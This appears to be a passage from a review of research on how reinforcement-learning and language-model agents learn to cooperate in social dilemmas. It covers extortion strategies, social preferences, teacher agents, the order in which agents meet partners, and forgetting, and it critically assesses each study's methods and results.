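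However, *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that two agents can start from constant defection and learn to cooperate. The agents use Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth. They learn a strategy called Pavlov, which cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. The proof requires, among other conditions, that the agent plays against itself. In simulations without that condition, agents still cooperated most of the time.

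The problem is much easier when the partner already repays cooperation, as tit for tat does in the ten-round game described earlier. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, points out that a learner trained half the time with tit for tat and half with a constant defector will cooperate with the first and defect against the second. But two selfish learners seldom come to play like tit for tat on their own, so the designer has to supply partners that respond to how the agent treats them, or set up the training so that such partners emerge.

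### Extortion

An ordinary learner does respond to its partner, but slowly. After each batch of games it shifts towards whatever earned more, so a partner that watches it over many games can steer it. Meulemans and colleagues call the ordinary learner "naive" and the watching agent "learning-aware". A naive learner maximises *J*(π₁, π₂), its reward in the current game. A learning-aware agent maximises the total over *M* successive games,

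Σₘ *J*(π₁ᵐ, π₂ᵐ),

where π₂ᵐ is the co-player's policy in game *m*, which depends on what the co-player learned from the games before.

The highest-scoring way to steer a naive learner is extortion, a strategy that rewards the other player for cooperating while taking the larger share. William Press and Freeman Dyson described such strategies in 2012. For example, suppose a player cooperates four times in five after its partner has cooperated, and always defects after its partner has defected. A partner that always defects soon earns nothing. If the partner always cooperates, it gives up 1 point each round and gets 2 points back in four rounds out of five, for an average gain of 0.6, while the extorter averages 1.2. The partner does best by cooperating, even though the extorter earns twice as much.

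If two of these extorters meet and both start by cooperating, cooperation dies out because each returns only four-fifths of the cooperation it receives. Each earns about 5 points in 100 rounds. Either could earn 8 by switching to tit for tat, or about 60 by always cooperating. Each extorter therefore gives the other a reason to cooperate more, and if both come to reciprocate every cooperative move, each earns 100.

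Meulemans and colleagues found this pattern in simulations with policies that depend only on the previous round. Learning-aware agents learned to extort naive learners, even if they started out always defecting. When two trained extorters played each other, both became cooperative. Groups that mixed naive and learning-aware agents also learned to cooperate, but groups of learning-aware agents alone kept defecting against each other. Without naive learners to observe, these agents could not learn that their own behaviour changes what a partner does later.

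Mutual extortion doesn't always end in cooperation. In an older method called LOLA, each agent calculates how its co-player would change over a number of future learning steps and accounts for this in its own learning. Meulemans and colleagues found that LOLA agents cooperated when they looked a few steps ahead, but when they looked many steps ahead, each tried to extort the other and both earned little. An agent that looks many steps ahead in effect practises on an imaginary learner that gives in easily. Looking only a few steps ahead keeps the imagined co-player close to the real one, which is itself an extorter and does not give in easily.

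The researchers also trained larger networks on a two-player version of Clean Up, the river-cleaning game from Melting Pot. Learning-aware agents got naive partners to do more than their share of the cleaning, yet those partners earned more than they did with agents trained by other methods. The learning-aware agents divided the cleaning more evenly when they played with one another. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they encouraged naive partners to cooperate in early games of a series and exploited them in later ones.

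### Cooperation in a mixed pool

Training with LOLA and related methods, such as Advantage Alignment, relies on assumptions about how the co-player learns. Other methods require a strict division between fast, naive learners and slow, learning-aware ones. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) achieved cooperation without those assumptions or that division, by changing only the mixture of partners.

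The agents play 100-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs described above. Half of each agent's games are against another learner. The other half are against fixed strategies, each defined by five random probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. The agent sees only the moves and rewards so far, not which kind of partner it has.

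Weis and colleagues tried two learning methods. One, A2C, is a standard form of reinforcement learning. The other, which they call Predictive Policy Improvement, trains a network to predict how a game will continue, including the agent's own moves. Before each move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds. After a history *x*, it chooses action *a* with a probability proportional to

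*p*(*a* | *x*) · exp(β *Q̂*(*x*, *a*)),

where *p* is the network's prediction, *Q̂* is the average reward in the simulated continuations and β controls how strongly that reward counts. The network then trains on the resulting games, so moves that lead to higher rewards gradually become more common.

With both methods, the learners came to cooperate with each other. They defected when Weis and colleagues removed the fixed strategies, so that each agent met only other learners. They also defected when the researchers kept the mixture but told each agent whom it was facing, by giving it the five numbers that define a fixed strategy or a label for another learner.

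Telling the agents whom they faced is the more informative of these changes because it leaves the mix of partners as it was. Removing the fixed strategies also doubles the share of games against another learner and, for the predictive method, changes the data used before the main training. An agent that knows whom it faces has no need to test its partner and adjust during the game, and it can learn a separate policy for other learners, which brings back the original problem. Without that information, an agent has to adapt as it plays, even with other learners, so its partner can influence it within a single game.

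#### Checking each step

Weis and colleagues explain the cooperation in three steps and ran a separate experiment for each.

The agent trained only with partners that played random fixed strategies, and was then tested with particular ones. Within a game, it worked out what kind of partner it had and moved towards the best response. This was in-context learning, meaning that the agent adapted to what it had seen so far without any change to its weights.

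The best response to a random strategy is usually to defect. Suppose a partner cooperates with probability *p* if the agent has just cooperated and *q* if it has just defected. By cooperating, the agent loses 1 point now and gains 2(*p* − *q*) points in the next round, so it benefits only if *p* exceeds *q* by more than one half. If *p* and *q* are random, that happens one time in eight. The partners in the experiment were slightly more complicated, but the agents in the mixed pool also defected often once they had identified a partner that did not behave like tit for tat.

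The researchers next froze the adaptive agent and trained a new agent against it, which learned extortion. Because the frozen agent still adapted within the game towards whatever earned it more points, the new agent could keep it cooperating by making cooperation just rewarding enough. With the predictive method, the extorter earned about 0.9 points per round, slightly less than the 1 point from mutual cooperation but more than its partner got. With A2C, it earned about 1.25. Weis and colleagues suspect that the A2C agent had found a more complex way to attack its particular partner, since its behaviour was less regular than ordinary extortion.

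Finally, Weis and colleagues trained two extorters against each other. During each game, each agent's pressure made the other more cooperative, and training then reinforced the change. Pairs trained with the predictive method learned to cooperate. A2C pairs also moved towards cooperation, but some later fell back into mutual defection, which the researchers attribute to unstable training.

The agents in this last experiment had trained in two stages, first with an adaptable partner and then with an equal. Meulemans and colleagues mention an earlier method that also moved gradually from naive partners to self-play. But agents in the mixed pool learned to cooperate without stages, and with A2C they did so more reliably than the staged pairs. This comparison does not isolate the effect of order, because the partners and the training settings also differed.

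#### What the cooperation rests on

The experiments cover one game with two players and two moves, and the networks are tiny, with 128 memory units. Weis and colleagues suggest that language models might learn to cooperate in the same way, since they already learn in context and train on varied behaviour. That is plausible, but a language model would meet partners whose actions are much harder to identify as cooperation or defection.

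A more basic limit is that these agents cooperate because their partners would otherwise retaliate. The training teaches them to find best responses, and the best response to an unconditional cooperator is to always defect. By the working definitions given earlier, this is closer to exploitation limited by retaliation than to a cooperative disposition. The frozen agent in the second experiment shows what may happen without that limit. It could adapt during a game but could not learn from one game to the next, and it ended up with the smaller share. Agents trained in a mixed pool might therefore treat their equals fairly but not anyone who can't retaliate.

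### Populations with different social preferences

A designer can also give agents some concern for others' rewards and vary how much they have. Psychologists use the term social value orientation for a person's preferred division of rewards between themselves and others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, express it as an angle. If agent *i* earns *rᵢ* and the rest of its group earn *r̄* on average, the observed angle is

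θ = arctan(*r̄* / *rᵢ*).

An agent that takes everything sees an angle of 0°, equal rewards give 45°, and an agent that earns nothing while the others prosper sees 90°. Each agent has a target angle, θ*, and during training it maximises

*Uᵢ* = *rᵢ* − *w* |θ* − θ|,

where *w* sets how much the agent loses by missing its target.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, which played Clean Up and HarvestPatch in random groups of five. In HarvestPatch, apples grow in patches, and a patch dies for good once an agent eats the last apple in it. All the agents in a uniform population had the same target angle, while the targets in a mixed population varied around an average. An equality score of 1 means every agent earned the same amount.

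| Population | HarvestPatch: total reward | HarvestPatch: equality | Clean Up: total reward | Clean Up: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All selfish (0°) | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All altruistic (90°) | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The purely altruistic populations earned a lot but shared it very unequally. Every agent wanted the others to have the rewards, but some agents still had to eat the apples, so most specialised in helping and a few in collecting. An agent that has learned only to help, or only to collect, may be of little use in a group that needs the other role.

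McKee and colleagues found that the median agent earned more in mixed populations than in uniform ones, with rewards of 27.8 compared with 15.8 in HarvestPatch and 14.4 compared with 4.2 in Clean Up. They conclude that mixed populations produce more general policies. However, the best mixed populations had an average target of 75°, and there was no uniform population at 75° to compare them with. When both kinds of population averaged 45°, mixing made little difference to the total reward in either game. The high rewards may come mainly from agents that care a great deal about others without being pure altruists. McKee and colleagues also measured rewards within each population, so the results don't show how well the agents would do with outsiders.

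#### A selfish agent among partners with mixed preferences

Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, did test agents with outsiders. They used a simpler definition, in which a partner with angle θ maximises

*rᵢ* cos θ + *r̄* sin θ.

For two-player games, they trained partners with angles of −15° (slightly spiteful), 0°, 60° and 75°. They froze these partners, trained an entirely selfish agent with them, and then tested that agent with Melting Pot's held-out players.

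In the Stag Hunt, the agent learned to cooperate with cooperative partners and defect against the others. In Chicken, where defecting against a cooperator gives the highest reward but mutual defection is the worst result for both, it tended to defect against cooperators and cooperate with defectors. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it defected against everyone.

The partners' preferences explain this failure. The experiment used the usual Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. Against a cooperator, a partner gets 3 cos θ + 3 sin θ by cooperating and 5 cos θ by defecting, so cooperating is better if θ is above about 34°. Against a defector, the threshold is about 14°. In a single round, partners at 60° and 75° therefore do better by cooperating whatever the other player does, and partners at −15° and 0° do better by defecting. No angle makes a partner prefer both to cooperate with cooperators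 and to defect against defectors. Madhushani and colleagues found that all their partners had learned unconditional strategies, against which a selfish agent does best by always defecting.

Variety did not reliably improve the test scores either. The agent scored higher than one trained with selfish partners in the Stag Hunt (0.876 compared with 0.856, on a scale from 0 to 1), but lower in Chicken (0.696 compared with 0.745) and the Prisoner's Dilemma (0.738 compared with 0.777). These are average rewards, so a higher score need not mean more cooperation. Still, the result helps explain why the mixed pool of Weis and colleagues worked. Some of their random strategies did reward cooperation, and their agents also played against other learners that they could influence.

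### Not knowing who is a friend

Baker varies the agents' preferences from game to game and makes the agents uncertain about them. He argues that agents trained only with cooperators would not learn how to respond to a defector, so they need to encounter both during training.

In each training game, agent *i* receives the reward

Σⱼ *Tᵢⱼ rⱼ*,

where *rⱼ* is what agent *j* earned and the weights *Tᵢⱼ* add up to 1. The program splits the agents into random groups, sets the weights between groups to zero and draws random weights within each group. An agent on its own is completely selfish. Each agent sees the weights only through random noise. The program draws the amount of noise separately for each agent, up to a maximum of σ_max, and tells the agent how noisy its own information is. For the test, Baker removes both the sharing and the noise, so each agent receives only its own reward and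 knows this.

In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Baker used, an agent that cooperates loses 2 points and gives its partner 4. If the agent puts a weight of *w* on its partner's reward, cooperating changes its own training reward by 4*w* − 2(1 − *w*), so it gains by cooperating when *w* is more than a third. Some partners therefore gain by cooperating but others don't, and an agent with poor information about the weights has to infer which kind of partner it has from that partner's actions.

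Baker ran the training ten times. Ordinary selfish learners ended up defecting. Agents trained with random preferences cooperated with copies of themselves in the selfish test and defected more against a constant defector than against a constant cooperator. They had learned to reciprocate rather than cooperate unconditionally, and they learned this faster when σ_max was higher.

When both agents received the same noisy information, they learned to defect. When their information was equally unreliable but the noise differed, they learned to cooperate with each other, but often kept cooperating with an agent that always defected. Reciprocity was strongest when the amount of noise also differed between agents, and it was much more stable when about one player in ten was an earlier version of the agent. Reciprocity never appeared when agents on a team always shared rewards almost equally and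 knew exactly who their teammates were.

Baker also tested whether reputation affected how agents behaved. In a group of three, two agents played at a time while the third watched. For the test, one agent watched until the last round and then played against an agent it had only observed. Agents trained with noisy preferences defected much more often if that opponent had been defecting against others. In a harder test, an agent had to distinguish a former partner from a known defector. It cooperated more with the former partner, but was far from perfect at telling them apart.

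The method gave less clear results in more complicated games. In Clean Up and a harvesting game, random preferences led to cooperation, but uncertainty about them made no important difference. In a simulated world with too little food, two agents cooperated in a stable alliance but kept the third away. Baker's method changes the agent's own training reward as well as its partners' behaviour, so the results don't show how much reciprocity would come from exposure to such partners alone.

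### A cooperative agent as a teacher

If selfish learners lack responsive partners, a designer could train one and use it to teach the rest. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) presents a teacher that needs to know only its own rewards.

The teacher learns a function *Q*(*s*, *a*, *b*), which estimates its future reward if it takes action *a* and its partner takes action *b* in situation *s*. It also learns to predict the partner's response, *b̂*, to each of its own possible actions. Its cooperative policy then aims for a high value of

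*Q*ᶜ = *Q*(*s*, *a*, *b*) + α *Q*(*s*, *b̂*, *a*).

The last term replaces the partner's actual reward with an estimate of what the teacher would earn in the partner's position. A second, defecting policy subtracts the term instead of adding it, so it tries to lower the partner's reward. This estimate assumes that the game has much the same logic for both players, although in tests where copies of the teacher played each other, the method also worked when their payoffs differed.

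A teacher that always follows the cooperative policy is easy to exploit. Morri and colleagues paired one with an ordinary selfish learner in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. By the end of training, the learner scored 3.7 points a round and the teacher 0.7.

The full version therefore switches between the two policies, an idea it takes from Lerer and Peysakhovich's reciprocating agent. After each move, the teacher calculates how much less the partner's action was worth to it than it would expect from a cooperative partner, and adds the difference, δ, to a running total:

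*Gₜ* = max(0, *Gₜ*₋₁ + δ*ₜ*).

If the total passes a threshold, the teacher defects for a fixed number of rounds, then resets the total and cooperates again. Compared with mutual cooperation, the pupil in this Prisoner's Dilemma gains 1 point from a single defection but loses 2 in each round of mutual defection that follows. Even a short punishment therefore leaves the pupil worse off for defecting, provided the teacher reacts quickly.

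Morri and colleagues tried a frozen teacher, which had trained beforehand with copies of itself, and one that was still learning alongside its pupil. They tested both in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a Stag Hunt and the Traveler's Dilemma. In the Traveler's Dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10. If the numbers match, both players receive that amount. Otherwise, both receive the lower number, with 2 added for the player who named it and 2 subtracted for the other. The table shows the two players' combined reward.

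| Game | Two ordinary learners | Frozen teacher and pupil | Learning teacher and pupil | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 | 6 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 | 8 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 | 20 |

These are strong results for simple games. In the two-player version of Clean Up, the switching teacher punished its pupil by zapping it, which freezes a player for a few turns. The pair earned 16 points on average, compared with 14 for two ordinary learners and 18 for a pupil whose teacher kept to the cooperative policy and zapped about half as often. Scores varied a lot between runs, so the ranking of the three is uncertain. Morri and colleagues suggest that punishment works less well when the main difficulty is dividing the work.

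#### Does cooperation outlast the teacher?

Morri and colleagues did not test what the pupils do after the teacher is gone. High scores with the teacher show that the teacher made cooperation the pupil's best policy, but another policy could be best with a different partner.

The closest evidence comes from Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, in which the helper is a planner outside the game that gives extra rewards and punishments. Two learners played 4,000 games with the planner and then 4,000 without it. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that the final probability of mutual cooperation was 99.6% in the Stag Hunt, 53.8% in Chicken and 0.48% in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation is stable in the Stag Hunt, so it no longer needed the planner. In the other two games, a player could again gain by defecting when the other cooperated.

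By the end of the first phase, the planner intervened very little in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the prospect of punishment was enough that the players hardly ever defected. A planner that rarely needs to punish players may therefore still be the only reason they cooperate.

These learners were much simpler than the pupils of Morri and colleagues. Each had a single number that set its probability of cooperating, so it couldn't remember a defection or punish one. A pupil that can respond to its partner's moves might learn something like tit for tat, and two such pupils could keep each other cooperative. But training with the teacher gives a pupil little reason to learn this, because it does well by always cooperating. If it learns to always cooperate, the next selfish learner it meets will exploit it.

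A designer could check this by freezing some of the pupils and pairing them with an agent that always defects, to see whether they ever retaliate. Other pupils could keep learning with one another, and with selfish learners that never had a teacher, for as long as the original training lasted.

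## Choosing the order in which partners appear

A designer who has reliable partners, unreliable partners and exploiters available must decide which of them the agent should meet first. The intuitive order is from easy partners to hard ones. Simple arithmetic shows when the order can make a difference.

### When order can matter

In the Stag Hunt described earlier, hunting stag is the better choice only if the partner hunts stag with a probability above three quarters. A learner might estimate this probability as the share of its past partners who hunted stag. After 20 partners who all hunted stag, its estimate is 1. If it then meets only hare hunters, the estimate falls to 20/26, or 0.77, after the sixth and to 20/27, or 0.74, after the seventh, when the learner switches to hunting hare.

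Suppose instead that the learner plays ten rounds with another learner that has the same history, right after meeting the 20 stag hunters. Both expect stag, so both hunt it, and each has now seen 30 stag moves. Meeting seven hare hunters then lowers the learner's estimate only to 30/37, and it keeps hunting stag. If the two learners meet after the hare hunters, their estimates are already below the threshold, so both hunt hare and their estimates fall further.

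| Order of partners | Estimate on meeting the fellow learner | What the two learners do | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 stag hunters, fellow learner, 7 hare hunters | 1.00 | Both hunt stag | 0.81 |
| 20 stag hunters, 7 hare hunters, fellow learner | 0.74 | Both hunt hare | 0.54 |

The order matters because the fellow learner behaves differently depending on what came before. The 27 fixed partners always leave the count at 20/27, whatever their order.

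Order can also matter with fixed partners if the learner gives some experiences more weight than others. For example, suppose a learner starts with an estimate of one half that a partner will hunt stag, and moves it a tenth of the way towards each new observation. After twenty stag hunters followed by seven hare hunters, its estimate is 0.45, so it hunts hare. If it meets the hare hunters first, its estimate ends at 0.91, so it hunts stag. Putting the reliable partners last therefore seems better, but the advantage is fragile, because two more hare hunters would push the estimate back below the three quarters needed to hunt stag.

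In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, no order of partners helps, because defecting always gives a higher reward. An agent might keep a habit of cooperating from an earlier phase, but further training on its own reward would gradually remove that habit.

Repeating the Prisoner's Dilemma turns it into something like the Stag Hunt. Over ten rounds, two players of tit for tat earn 30 each, and two constant defectors earn 10 each. When tit for tat meets a constant defector, tit for tat earns 9 and the defector earns 14. An agent that has to choose between these two strategies does better with tit for tat if more than one in 17 of its partners play it. A first phase with partners that reciprocate could therefore get cooperation started, although an agent that isn't limited to these two strategies would still learn to defect in the last round. Weis and colleagues also relied on responsive partners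 in their stepwise training, where agents learned to extort an adaptable partner before they faced each other.

### Stronger or weaker teammates first

*Curriculum Learning for Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) is the most direct test of partner order so far. Bhati, Gottipati and colleagues trained two agents together for 10,000 games of Overcooked and saved one of them after 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 games. The three frozen copies served as low-, medium- and high-skilled teammates for new agents, called students here. One group of students played with the teammates in rising order of skill, for about 3,333 games each, and another group played with them in falling order. Each group had five training runs.

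The rising order brought higher team rewards early on, but the falling order overtook it in the last third of training and finished ahead. Bhati and colleagues therefore rank falling skill above rising skill, though they concede that the last teammate might explain the higher reward. By then, the falling group was playing with the low-skilled teammate and the rising group with the high-skilled one. Among other students, who kept a single teammate throughout, team reward was highest with the low-skilled teammate and lowest with the high-skilled one. The falling group could therefore have finished ahead even if both groups had learned the same things.

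Surprisingly, the least trained teammate brought the best team results. It apparently did the work itself, since students paired with it earned almost no individual reward. The longer-trained teammates may have come to depend on habits of their original partner that a new student didn't share. The medium-skilled teammate was the best compromise. Students who kept it throughout earned the highest individual reward and one of the highest team rewards, so neither curriculum improved on a single well-chosen teammate.

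It would be fairer to freeze the students after training and test each one with all three teammates and some held-out partners. Only comparing students' scores with the same teammate would provide evidence about order. The experiment also needs a group that meets the three teammates in shuffled order.

Swapping partners in this way can overturn the impression that team scores give. Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, save a learner and its partner before training (*F*₀ and *P*₀) and afterwards (*F*ₜ and *P*ₜ), and test all four pairings. The team's improvement then splits into three terms:

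*J*(*F*ₜ, *P*ₜ) − *J*(*F*₀, *P*₀) = [*J*(*F*ₜ, *P*₀) − *J*(*F*₀, *P*₀)] + [*J*(*F*₀, *P*ₜ) − *J*(*F*₀, *P*₀)] + *S*.

The first bracket is the learner's own gain, the second is the partner's, and *S* is what the two achieve only in combination. In one set of short training runs on a navigation task, the team's score rose by 1.07, but the learner's own gain was −0.12, meaning that it did worse with the untrained version of its partner after training than before. The whole improvement came from the partner's progress and the pair's adaptation to each other.

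A program can also choose the sequence. *ROTATE* (2025) describes a teammate generator that looks for partners with whom the agent has high regret, as the adversary of Chaudhary and colleagues does. As the agent improves, the generator has to find other weaknesses, which creates a curriculum without a human planning it. The generator must propose teammates that can do well with at least one partner. If an agent trained this way beats one trained with a fixed population, the reason may be which teammates it met rather than when it met them. A researcher could test this by recording the teammates one agent met, then training one new agent with them in the original order and another with them in shuffled order.

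### A sequence of games for language models

*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) varied the order of games and kept the partners the same. The players were four language models from 2024, and the target was ten rounds of the public goods game described earlier, with the same multiplier of 1.6 but 20 tokens per player in each round. After contributing, players could spend tokens to punish each other, and each token spent took 3 from the punished player.

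In the planned curriculum, the group first played a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs, then a four-player version, then a short public goods game without punishment. After each game, another model, Claude Opus 4.1, read the record and wrote a lesson of two or three sentences, which went into the players' prompts for later games. The players' weights never changed. The table shows the average number of tokens each player ended with in the target game.

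| Earlier games | Average payoff | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 211.7 | 22.7 |
| Short public goods game only | 199.0 | 52.8 |
| All the games, shuffled | 182.0 | 39.8 |
| All the games, in the planned order | 153.6 | 40.1 |

There were 29 trials of the planned order and 30 of each alternative. Results varied a lot within each group, but the gap of 28 tokens between the shuffled and planned orders is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. At first sight, this looks like a harmful effect of order.

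The way the games were shuffled weakens that conclusion. Madmoun and Lahlou randomised the order of the games, and in at least one shuffled trial the target game came third of four, so players had received only two lessons before it, compared with three in the planned order. If the target game was equally likely to take any position, the shuffled players had received 1.5 lessons on average. They may have done better simply because they had read less advice.

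The baseline is also uncertain. In a separate comparison, Madmoun and Lahlou report an average of 184.4 tokens for what appears to be the same game with no earlier games and no communication. That is 27 tokens below the 211.7 in the table and almost the same as the shuffled result.

To find out what had caused the harm, Madmoun and Lahlou repeated the planned sequence with neutral lessons, such as a reminder to consider the options carefully. The average payoff rose to 251.1, the highest of all. The original lessons were strong conclusions drawn from very short games. One was to defect from the first round, because three rounds leave too little time to punish a defector. A player in the target game then cited the earlier lessons as its reason for defecting immediately, although it now had ten rounds and a means of punishment. The researchers found this "learned pessimism" in 62% of the reasoning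 they examined from the original curriculum and in under 5% with neutral lessons.

The written lessons therefore caused the harm, but the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of experience itself. Each prompt contained the history of the current game, but the lessons seem to have been all that players carried over from earlier games, so players with neutral lessons carried over almost nothing.

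The reported cooperation rates are 0.0% for both the original and the neutral lessons, which doesn't fit the payoffs. Players who contribute nothing and punish nobody end with exactly 200 tokens. Each token in the pot adds 0.6 to the group's total, so an average payoff of 251.1 requires players to have contributed an average of at least 85 tokens each, or 43% of their allowance. The cooperation rate therefore can't be a measure of contributions. With the original lessons, the average payoff was 153.6, less than players would have earned by keeping everything. Each token spent on punishment costs the group 4, so these players must have spent an average of at least 11.6 tokens each on punishing one another. The low payoffs may reflect wasteful punishment as much as reluctance to contribute.

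No agents in this experiment started with a cooperative game, and Madmoun and Lahlou list that as a missing control, along with human-written lessons. A Stag Hunt would be a natural first game. They ran one separately, with four players who each earned 10 if all hunted stag. Four different models never hunted stag without communication, but did so 96.7% of the time when each could first broadcast a single non-binding word. When players fail to cooperate only because they doubt the others will, letting them talk may help as much as carefully ordering their partners. Training that changes the weights might also carry lessons forward differently, and later post-training could change them again.

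Economists have tested whether early experience of cooperation makes people cooperate more later. In *Increasing Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemmas by Establishing a Precedent of Efficiency in Coordination Games* (2000), Knez and Camerer found that groups who had learned to coordinate well in one game cooperated more in a later Prisoner's Dilemma, though this depended on how similar the two games looked. In *Habits of Virtue* (2016), Peysakhovich and Rand randomly assigned people to repeated games that either could or could not sustain cooperation, then had everyone play the same one-shot games. Those from the cooperative setting were more generous and more willing to punish selfishness. Random assignment and a shared final test make these experiments good models for work with artificial agents. By contrast, *Social setting, intuition, and experience in lab experiments* (Capraro and Cococcioni,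 2018) compared people in India who did or did not report having taken part in similar studies. Under time pressure, the experienced group gave away about 30% of their money and the inexperienced group about 20%, but people who take part in many experiments may differ in other ways too. The randomised studies varied what people experienced first, but a test of order would also have to give both groups the same experiences in opposite orders.

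### One partner after another in Hanabi

*Continuous Coordination As a Realistic Scenario for Lifelong Learning* (Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan and colleagues, 2021) introduced Lifelong Hanabi, a test in which the game stays the same and only the partner changes. The researchers first trained more than 100 agents by self-play, using ten methods. One of them, the learner, then trained with five others in turn, for a fixed amount of training with each. The researchers chose five partners that scored badly with each other, so the learner had to adjust to different conventions, and kept those partners frozen.

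Let *a*ᵢ,ⱼ be the learner's score with partner *j* after it has finished training with partner *i*, rescaled so that a perfect game counts as 1. After *t* partners, the amount the learner has forgotten about an earlier partner *j* is its best previous score with that partner minus its present one:

*f*ⱼ = max(*a*₁,ⱼ, …, *a*ₜ₋₁,ⱼ) − *a*ₜ,ⱼ.

If the learner once scored 0.8 with its first partner and scores 0.3 after training with the fifth, it has forgotten 0.5. The overall forgetting score is the average over all the earlier partners. To measure generalisation, Nekoei and colleagues take *K* agents that the learner never trained with and average its improvement with them from the start of the sequence to the end, after *T* partners:

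(1/*K*) Σₖ (*a*_T,ₖ − *a*₀,ₖ).

The experiments compared several ways of limiting forgetting. Replay draws each update equally from stored experience with earlier partners and new experience with the current one. Elastic weight consolidation discourages changes to the network weights that matter most for earlier partners. The experiments also included a learner trained on a mixture of games with all five partners, as an upper limit. Each method was run with two optimisers, the procedures that turn errors into weight changes. Adam adjusts the size of the changes for each weight and learns faster here than plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

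| Training | Optimiser | Average score with the five partners | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| In sequence, no safeguard | Adam | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| In sequence, with replay | Adam | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| In sequence, with weight consolidation | Adam | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| All partners mixed | Adam | 0.70 | 0 |
| In sequence, no safeguard | SGD | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| In sequence, with replay | SGD | 0.50 | 0.05 |
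| All partners mixed | SGD | 0.50 | 0 |

With Adam, the mixture beat every sequence by a wide margin. With SGD, sequences did as well as the mixture, because the learner changed less with each new partner and so forgot less. How much harm a sequence does can therefore depend on the optimiser, which has nothing to do with the partners. Anyone who compares two orders should repeat the comparison with a second optimiser before drawing general conclusions.

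The sequence did help learners play with strangers. Nekoei and colleagues tested the learners with 20 unfamiliar agents from all the training methods. On Hanabi's normal 25-point scale, one learner using replay rose from 8.2 before the sequence to 16.3 afterwards. Another learner with the same starting score reached 17.9 when it trained with the mixture. The best score, 19.2, came from a learner that had also trained to predict its own cards, but it had already scored 17.8 before it met the five partners. As in the experiments of Hu and colleagues, card prediction made agents much more compatible. All three learners' scores with copies of themselves fell by between 1.5 and 3 points.

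The learner's scores with partners it had not yet trained with tended to rise when it started on a new partner and fall as training with that partner continued. It seems to have learned something generally useful first and the partner's peculiarities later, which suggests that phases should be short.

These results compare a sequence of partners with a mixture, but not one sequence with another. Nekoei and colleagues suggest studying the order of partners as a next step. They also report that, in preliminary trials, current methods had extreme difficulty with a sequence of partners that were themselves learning. This is a problem for staged exposure because the Stag Hunt example suggests that order matters most with learning partners.

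### Starting alone or in small groups

Some curricula increase the number of agents instead of changing who they are. In *From Few to More* (2019), Wang, Yang and colleagues trained teams in the strategy game StarCraft II, first in battles with five units on each side, then ten, then fifteen. Each unit was a separate agent whose network could handle a varying number of teammates, so the agents could carry what they learned into the next phase. Agents that trained only on the fifteen-a-side battle with a basic learning method never won, even with 7.5 million training steps, as many as the whole staged programme. In a simpler battle game, the armies grew from 10 to 50 agents in five phases. With the best version of the network, the staged army on average destroyed all 50 opponents and had 20 survivors, while an army trained from scratch destroyed 32 and had fewer than one survivor.

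*Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling* (Grupen, Lee and Selman, 2022) started with individual skill. Three pursuers had to catch an evader faster than any of them, and they earned a positive reward only for a capture. Untrained pursuers hardly ever catch such an evader, so they get almost no positive reward to learn from. Grupen and colleagues therefore started the pursuers 20% faster than the evader and gradually slowed them down. In the opening phase, a fixed rule also steered each pursuer straight at the evader without regard to its teammates, and the networks learned from these chases. In ten training runs, removing either part made the method fail. With both parts, the pursuers eventually caught an evader moving at twice their speed, while the other strategies tested failed once the pursuers moved at 80% of the evader's speed.

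Staged training has a large advantage over training from scratch in both studies, because an agent needs an easier version to learn anything when the full task almost never produces a reward. This supports including easy tasks more than it supports putting them first. Mixing battles of five, ten and fifteen units from the beginning would also give the agents some early victories, but neither paper reports such a mixture. It might work as well as staging, or the hard battles might waste two-thirds of the early training. The studies also provide little evidence about cooperative disposition, because all the teammates had the same goal and trained together.

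### When early experience does lasting damage

The learner in Lifelong Hanabi was too strongly influenced by its latest partner. Neural networks can also fit early experience so closely that later learning suffers. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) call this tendency the primacy bias in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They demonstrated it with a simulated four-legged robot learning to run. After the robot had collected 100 observations, they updated its network 100,000 times on those observations alone and then resumed normal training. The robot had still not recovered after almost a million further observations.

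In a second experiment, Nikishin and colleagues trained another agent with nine updates per step instead of the usual one, and it performed badly. They then gave all the experience it had collected to a fresh network with the same settings, which learned quickly. The original agent had therefore gathered useful data but could no longer learn from it.

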